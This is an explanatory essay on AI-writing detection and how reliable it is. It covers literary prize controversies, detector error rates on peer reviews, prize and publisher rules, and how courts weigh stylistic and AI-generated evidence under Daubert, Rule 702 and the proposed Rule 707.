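The prize's trustees spent a month on their review and published more detail than the Commonwealth Foundation had. According to the Caine Prize's *Press*, they interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent digital forensic investigator analysed the metadata of his drafts. Kundizeza had created four Word documents before the final submission, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing between April and June 2025. The trustees found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story, and they confirmed the award on 11 November.

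These records are stronger evidence because they date from more than a year before the accusation, when Kundizeza had no particular reason to fake them, and because some came from the publisher. The 27 hours are weaker evidence than they sound. If the figure comes from Word's own counter of editing time, it measures roughly how long the files were open, not whether the writer was composing or copying. A description of how the plot and sentences changed between the four drafts would have been more informative.

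Hachette discontinued the British edition of the horror novel *Shy Girl* and cancelled the American one after readers pointed out signs of AI. Its author said that an editor she had hired for an earlier, self-published version had used AI. A writer can therefore honestly deny using AI even though the book contains AI prose. The University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) predicts that the scandal will taint the author whatever the truth is. In September the organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary award, investigated a novel by the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien and dropped it from their longlist. Orélien denies using AI.

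### Writers whose English the detectors may not know

Many of the writers accused in 2026 are Black, and the Caine Prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, told NPR that racism is at work. The bias could be in whose writing gets checked or in how the detector classifies it.

*The Atlantic* had the earlier winners of both prizes scanned too, so it didn't single out one writer within a prize, though it could still have singled out the prizes. Vara had also investigated a *New York Times* essay whose author acknowledged using several AI products, so she didn't look only at African and Caribbean writing. Scanning the winners of comparable British and American prizes would be a fairer test.

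*Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) calls detectors biased against "non-standard" English and cites the 2023 experiment with TOEFL essays, which tested detectors that are now obsolete. Most Trinidadians grow up speaking English, so studies of English learners, including the recent reassuring ones, are weak evidence either way about how detectors treat Trinidadians' writing. The results for earlier prizewinners are better evidence, but only about 11 of the 55 winners were Caribbean, and 11 clean results are consistent with a false positive rate of up to 24%.

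Yudhanjaya Wijeratne, whose post appears in Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Thrown Into Crisis* (2026), wrote that Pangram sometimes flags writing from South Asia as partly AI-generated, but "almost never this high". His remark supports the accusation against Nazir's story, but it also suggests that a low or middling score is weaker evidence of AI use for South Asian writers than for others.

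Some critics argued that such prizes reward a postcolonial formula so predictable that a chatbot can reproduce it. Kejera, who was on the Commonwealth shortlist in 2020, reread every winning story since 2012 to check this. The stories shared some features, such as reflective characters and little plot, but he found them too experimental to be formulaic. Pangram's results support him, because the detector would probably have flagged some of the older winners if they had been as generic as chatbot fiction. Kejera himself distrusts the tool and objects that nobody asked the authors' permission to scan their work.

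Suspicion of AI use also affects school students. Global Voices relays the account of a Trinidadian schoolgirl whose coursework must stay below a set AI score. She deliberately adds mistakes to pass the check, then loses marks for them.

### Counting AI-written peer reviews

Desai and colleagues collected 1,559 signed journal reviews, and Pangram labelled 770 of them (49%) AI-generated. Earlier, in November 2025, Pangram had labelled about 21% of reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, fully AI-generated. The two figures don't measure a trend, because journals and conferences recruit different reviewers and Pangram changed its detector in between.

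An estimate for a whole group can be useful despite errors that would seriously harm individuals. The table shows what the 770 flags would mean at different false positive rates, assuming that Pangram catches 97% of AI-written reviews.

| False positive rate | Estimated share of reviews written by AI | Reviewers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 51% | 0 |
| 3.1% | 49% | about 25 |
| 10% | 45% | about 85 |
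| 20% | 38% | about 193 |

Saha and colleagues measured the 3.1% and 20% rates on human reviews polished under strict and loose instructions, respectively. Even at a rate of 10%, an editor could fairly announce that AI wrote nearly half of the reviews. But an editor who accused all 770 reviewers of misconduct would falsely accuse about 85 people and could not tell which ones.

A group estimate requires only the detector's two error rates, but a judgment about one reviewer also depends on that person's writing habits, which may be unusual. The last row of the table shows how far off the group estimate could be if the false positive rate is much higher than expected.

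A journal can act on the group figure without accusing anyone, for instance by changing its instructions or recruiting more reviewers. Whether a person or an AI wrote a review, the editor can also reject it for its faults, such as criticising an experiment that isn't in the paper.

### What organisers and publishers now require

The Caine Prize now requires publishers to make an AI declaration for every story they submit, and shortlisted writers to make their own. According to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026), the rules ban AI translations and AI-generated text, including text a person has since rewritten, but allow grammar and spelling tools. The organisers need a writer's consent before they run a detector. This protects unpublished work, but it wouldn't have prevented the accusation against Kundizeza, because the magazine that made it didn't need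 anyone's permission. The organisers should decide in advance what they will conclude if a writer refuses consent.

Other rules are stricter or less settled. The Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival forbids entrants to its story contest to use language models for anything, including editing and summarising. The *New York Times* has barred freelancers from using AI as a "collaborative editor", which is how the essay's author described her use of it. The Commonwealth Foundation still has people read every entry to its *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* and does not put entries through an AI system, but it says it is reviewing its processes for 2027 and has begun discussing with other organisations how prizes might use detectors.

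The Authors Guild, the main American association of published writers, warns against accusing anyone based only on a detector's result. Britain's Society of Authors offers a logo for "human authored" books.

Rules for scientific papers and reviews vary just as much. Some journals let reviewers polish a review with AI, while the NeurIPS position paper track rejected papers based on Pangram's label.

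A dishonest writer can easily sign a false declaration. But requiring one forces organisers to say what they forbid, and reminds honest writers to ask whether a hired editor or translator used a chatbot. Signing one also gives writers good reason to keep dated drafts. They could send copies to a friend or an editor as they work, so that someone else can confirm when the drafts existed.

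## Style as evidence in court

Unlike a prize committee considering a disputed story, a court has to follow rules about which evidence a jury may hear. Judges applied those rules to disputed writing long before chatbots existed, mostly in cases about which person had written a text.

### Semicolons in a murdered woman's emails

Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. Zeng and Nini recount that he had noticed she often used semicolons, so he used them too. The forensic linguists on the case saw that he used them for a different grammatical purpose than she did. One writer might use a semicolon to join two complete sentences, for instance, and another to add an afterthought. Counting semicolons alone would have made the forged emails seem more like Debbie's.

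Few people other than Debbie and her husband could have been writing the emails, so the linguists had to choose between only two known writers. Other murder cases involved a similar choice. The killers of Danielle Jones in 2001, Jenny Nicholl in 2005 and Amanda Birks in 2009 all sent texts from their victims' phones. An anonymous letter that anyone in a city might have posted is much harder to attribute.

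Knowing what the police hope to prove can bias even a good analyst. Grant describes a call from London's anti-terrorism police in August 2004. They had arrested a suspect, Dhiren Barot, and would have to release him in 40 hours unless they could prove that he had written a 30-page document. Grant gathered a team and reached Scotland Yard that afternoon. He now thinks he had compromised the analysis before it began, because he knew whom the police suspected and how badly they needed to confirm it. Barot later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to murder, but his plea doesn't show that the procedure was sound.

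### Two failures

In the early 1990s English courts heard evidence from a method called cusum, short for "cumulative sum". Its inventor, the Scottish clergyman Andrew Morton, believed that each person uses certain kinds of word at a steady rate, such as words of two or three letters and words that begin with a vowel. The analyst counts the words in each sentence, subtracts the average, and keeps a running total:

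S_k = (x₁ − x̄) + (x₂ − x̄) + … + (x_k − x̄)

Here x₁ to x_k are the lengths of the first k sentences and x̄ is the average length. Suppose five sentences have 10, 14, 22, 18 and 16 words. The average is 16, and the running totals of the differences from it are −6, −8, −2, 0 and 0. If the sentences contain 5, 7, 11, 9 and 8 of the habit words, the average is 8 and the totals are −3, −4, −1, 0 and 0. When the two sets of totals are plotted to suitable scales, the lines coincide. Morton took a gap between the lines as a sign that someone else had written or inserted part of the text.

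The Court of Appeal in London heard cusum evidence in the appeal of Tommy McCrossen in July 1991, and other defendants soon used it to argue that the police had made up parts of their confessions. The statisticians Hilton and Holmes, among others, tested the method and found in 1993 that its results were unreliable. The lines coincide in the example only because exactly half the words in every sentence are habit words, and real people do not write that regularly. The analyst also chose the scale and then judged the gap between the lines by eye. On British television, Morton failed to tell the writing of a convicted criminal from that of the Lord Chief Justice.

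The tests were inexpensive and needed only texts of known authorship, so somebody could have run them before any court heard evidence based on the method. A cusum chart also looks scientific to a juror, and so does a detector's report with a percentage and coloured highlighting.

Donald Foster, an English professor at Vassar College, relied more on his own reading. He became famous in 1996 for naming the journalist Joe Klein as the anonymous author of the novel *Primary Colors*, which Klein admitted after months of denials. Foster had also argued that Shakespeare wrote the 1612 poem "A Funeral Elegy", but in 2002 he conceded that John Ford was the likelier author. After the murder of six-year-old JonBenét Ramsey in Colorado, he wrote to the child's mother that he was certain of her innocence, but he later told the police that she had written the ransom note.

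In a 2003 *Vanity Fair* article, Foster linked the scientist Steven Hatfill to the anthrax letters that had killed five Americans in 2001. Hatfill sued for defamation, and the parties settled in 2007. In 2008 the US Justice Department cleared him and blamed another scientist. The article relied on Hatfill's travels and career as well as his writing, so the mistake was not purely a failure of style analysis. But nobody knew how often Foster was wrong, and one celebrated success had made that easy to overlook.

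### The rules for expert evidence

In American federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. The Supreme Court set out the main considerations in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* in 1993, and in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* in 1999 it extended the judge's duty to experts of every kind. Mikros lists the factors:

- whether anyone can test the technique
- whether its users have published it and submitted it to peer review
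- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how experts apply it
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now addresses the same questions. The side that calls the expert must show the judge that the testimony will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment made explicit that each point must be more likely true than not. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, explains that many courts had been leaving these points to the jury, treating them as matters of how much weight the evidence deserved.

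Some state courts, including New York's, still apply the older *Frye* test, under which the main question is whether the relevant field generally accepts the method.

English criminal courts have no statute like Rule 702. Judges have held that an expert's opinion needs a sufficiently reliable scientific basis, and since 2014 a practice direction has listed points for them to consider, including the quality of the data, the margin of uncertainty, whether other specialists have reviewed the material, and whether the expert followed established practice. The Law Commission proposed a statutory test in 2011, but the government chose not to legislate.

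English courts have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone gives them reason to doubt it. In January 2025 the government asked whether that should change, after the Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of innocent branch managers using evidence from faulty accounting software. The presumption would do little to show that an AI detector's result was correct, because a detector that works as intended still flags some human writers.

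### An AI detector under these rules

An AI detector easily meets the first Daubert factor, testability, because anyone can run it on texts of known origin. It meets this factor far better than the cusum technique did in 1991.

A detector's error rate is known only for the kinds of text it has been tested on. Pangram's clean record in the tests by Desai and colleagues covers fairly long English texts, mostly essays, news, reviews and fiction. A party trying to prove that AI wrote a long English opinion article could fairly cite that record. The record is much weaker evidence of the detector's accuracy on a 100-word threatening email, or on a witness statement that a police officer typed up from an interview. For witness statements, a party could run the detector on, say, 300 taken before ChatGPT's release. If it flagged none of them, its false positive rate on such statements would very probably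 be below 1%.

The other side can run an even more useful test by checking the detector on the accused writer's older work. Suppose the writer has 60 reports from before 2022 and the detector flags six of them. The false positive rate for this writer is then about 10%, whatever it is for the public, and a flag from a detector with 97% recall has a likelihood ratio of about 10 instead of several thousand. A lawyer whose client faces a detector's score should probably ask for this test first.

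Detectors are weaker on peer review and standards. Researchers outside the companies that make them have published tests of several detectors, but a case can take two years to reach trial, and by then the company may have withdrawn the version that flagged the text. Companies also set their own thresholds and their own definitions of "mixed."

Specialists disagree about whether AI detectors are generally accepted. Mikros concluded in 2025 that they were not yet reliable forensic instruments in high-stakes settings, partly because of the 2023 experiment with TOEFL essays. That evidence is out of date for the best detectors, but his demand for error rates on the relevant group of writers still applies. Detector results may well be easier to admit in federal court, where a detector's test results count directly, than in New York's state courts, where the disagreement among specialists could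 be enough to exclude them.

A company may also refuse to reveal its training data or its model. Courts have dealt with this in disputes over DNA software, and in 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered that a defendant's experts be given the source code of a commercial program. The code of a neural network, and the billions of numbers inside it, would explain much less. Access to a working copy of the detector version that flagged the text would help the defence more, because its experts could then measure the detector's errors themselves.

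The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules takes a similar position in a draft note for judges. Under the note, if nobody can explain how an AI system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown it to be reliable. An expert can overcome this by describing the system's training and presenting validation studies with a low error rate. Judges should also consider whether independent evaluators and the opposing side can get access to the system, what records it keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. A detector company that archived its old versions and licensed them to defence experts could meet most of these criteria, while a school official who pasted an essay into a chatbot and kept no record of the prompt would meet almost none.

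### When no expert testifies

All these rules depend on an expert testifying. If a police officer tells the jury that a program labelled an email as AI-written, Rule 702 may not apply. In the abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School says that no evidence rule squarely stops an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

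Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. It was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases. Others saw no problem yet, and most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

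In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead. The new draft would ordinarily require a party offering AI output to bring an expert to explain it, with other proof allowed only in exceptional circumstances. The committee did not send this draft out for comment. In June the Standing Committee, which supervises the committee, also decided not to act for now, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date for any version more than three years away.

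Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October on whether the rule is needed. By early November, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. So American federal courts have no special rule for a detector's output and may not get one.

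Bellin would treat the output as hearsay, under the rule that generally stops witnesses from repeating what other people told them. He thinks the rule's many exceptions would separate good AI evidence from bad surprisingly well. The committee doubts that the existing rule applies, because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine a program. An advantage of Bellin's proposal is that it would keep out casual chatbot verdicts by default. But a judge deciding whether to make an exception for a serious detector would probably still ask about error rates.

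The new edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for federal judges, has a chapter on AI. According to Dellefave's *What the New Reference Manual for Scientific Evidence Teaches Us About AI* (2026), it discusses judges as "AI gatekeepers" who will probably apply the familiar rules: Rule 401 on relevance, Rule 403 on evidence that could mislead a jury, and Rule 702 with *Daubert*. Dellefave expects many of the disputes to be about access to algorithms and training data and about possible bias.

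The committee is also holding in reserve a draft Rule 901(c) on evidence fabricated with generative AI, including text. A party who called an email fake would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding, not just make the claim. The party relying on the email would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. A detector's flag, though an obvious choice for that first step, would be weak evidence on its own. If a man has a chatbot draft a threat and then sends it, the threat is still his. Courts more often need to know who sent or adopted a text than who chose the words.

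### How AI use in court papers has come to light

Courts have already dealt with AI-assisted documents in their cases, and lawyers or judges mostly discovered the AI use by checking sources. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* reviews four American rulings on expert witnesses, none of which depended on a detector.

| Case | How the AI use came out | What the court did |
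|---|---|---|
| *Kohls v. Ellison*, 2025 | The declaration cited two articles that don't exist | Excluded the expert's testimony |
| *Concord v. Anthropic*, 2025 | The declaration cited a nonexistent article | Struck out one paragraph |
| *Matter of Weber*, 2024 | The expert admitted it on the stand | Rejected the valuation |
| *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight*, 2025 | The expert had used AI to confirm his findings | Allowed the testimony |

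The expert in *Kohls* was Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor whom Minnesota had asked to explain the dangers of deepfakes. The judge excluded his declaration because the false citations had destroyed her confidence in the rest, though she did not fault him for using AI. She suggested that lawyers may need to ask their experts whether they used AI and how they checked the results.

In *Concord*, the cited article was real, and a correct link to it appeared elsewhere. Anthropic's side had used a language model to format the reference, and the model garbled it. The faulty citation therefore showed that a model had been used on the footnote, but it was not evidence that a model had written the argument.

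The expert in *Weber* checked his calculations with a chatbot but couldn't remember his prompts or explain the chatbot's sources. The court, which applies the *Frye* test, held that lawyers must disclose AI use in expert evidence and that a court should hold a hearing before admitting such evidence. The expert in *Ferlito* wrote his report from decades of experience before he consulted a chatbot.

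A nonexistent source can be strong evidence of AI use, but finding none is very weak evidence against it. Suppose that an invented article appears in one in 20 AI-drafted declarations and in one in 10,000 of those that people draft alone. Finding one then gives a likelihood ratio of 500 in favour of AI, while finding none gives a ratio of 0.95, which barely changes the odds. Checking references also catches only careless users.

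None of these courts had to decide who wrote each sentence. A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its accuracy, so the false citation was enough. The judges in the student cases were reviewing whether a school had acted fairly, so they did not have to rule on detectors under Rule 702.

### What the expert should say

Judges have sometimes let linguists describe similarities between texts but not conclude who wrote them. In *United States v. Van Wyk*, in 2000, a federal judge in New Jersey let an FBI specialist point out features that threatening letters shared with the defendant's known writings, but not say that the defendant wrote the letters. This guards against overconfidence but leaves the jury to guess how many other people write that way.

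A likelihood ratio supplies the missing information without naming an author. The expert might say:

"The features of this letter are about 40 times more probable if the defendant wrote it than if another adult from the same region did. I measured this on letters of similar length by known writers."

The statement includes both hypotheses and the source of the number. An expert on AI detectors could likewise report that a program flags about 97% of AI-written texts of a given kind and at most 0.03% of human ones. Claims such as "AI wrote this" or "the defendant is the author" are different because they also depend on the rest of the evidence, such as who had a motive and who had access to the computer, which the jury hears but the expert usually doesn't.

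Some courts object to likelihood ratios. In *R v T*, a murder appeal decided in 2010, the English Court of Appeal criticised a footwear expert who had calculated them from uncertain figures on shoe sales without telling the jury. It ruled that experts should not use such formulas where the underlying statistics are too weak. The objection is fair when a ratio lacks sound data, and authorship analysts can address it by calibrating their methods on texts like those in the case. An expert without suitable texts should say so, rather than replace the figure with a phrase like "strong support".

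Even a sound ratio is easy to misread. Suppose an anonymous letter shows a set of habits that only one writer in 1,000 has, and the defendant has them all. The chance that a randomly chosen other person would write like this is one in 1,000. A prosecutor might mistake that for the chance that somebody else wrote the letter, but in a town with 20,000 other adults, about 20 would have the same habits.

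The table shows how much the same evidence is worth depending on how many possible writers the other facts of the case leave. It assumes that the defendant always shows these habits and that, before the style evidence is considered, each possible writer is equally likely to have written the text.

| Other people who could have written it | Chance the defendant wrote it |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5% |
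| 200 | 83% |
| 9 | 99% |

Lawyers call the prosecutor's mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, and the Court of Appeal warned against it in DNA cases in the 1990s. The defence can make the opposite mistake by arguing that the style evidence is worthless because 20 other people in town share the style. The evidence has still cut the list of suspects from about 20,000 to about 20.

The expert also has to measure how common the habit is among people who could have written the letter, not among the general public. If the nine others are all accountants and one accountant in 50 writes like this, the ratio is 50 instead of 1,000, and the chance that the defendant wrote the letter falls from 99% to about 85%.

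An analyst can make a style look rarer than it is by choosing the features after seeing that they match. This risk exists even in the best-known American case, that of the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski. The FBI listed many words and phrases that his manifesto shared with his earlier writing. The defence's linguist objected that twelve of them, including "at any rate" and "presumably", could appear in any argumentative text. Coulthard relates that the FBI then searched the web and found about three million pages with at least one of the twelve, but only 69 with all of them, all copies of the manifesto. That is a strong reply, especially as the defence had picked the twelve for being ordinary. But all twelve came from a list of expressions that the FBI had already found in both texts, and almost any two long texts by educated people share some combination that few others contain. A fairer test would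 be to take pairs of texts by different writers, pick out the shared expressions in the same way, and see how often the combination was unique.

Language models that can name writers create a new way to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the police ask a model who wrote an anonymous letter, and it names a local blogger. A linguist then compares the letter with the blog and reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The jury shouldn't treat this as independent confirmation, because the model probably picked the blogger for the same writing habits. With millions of bloggers to choose from, it would find somebody whose style fits even if the real writer had never published anything. The jury could still use the linguist's ratio, but it would have to start from the odds before the model's answer, which it can do only if the police disclose how they found their suspect.
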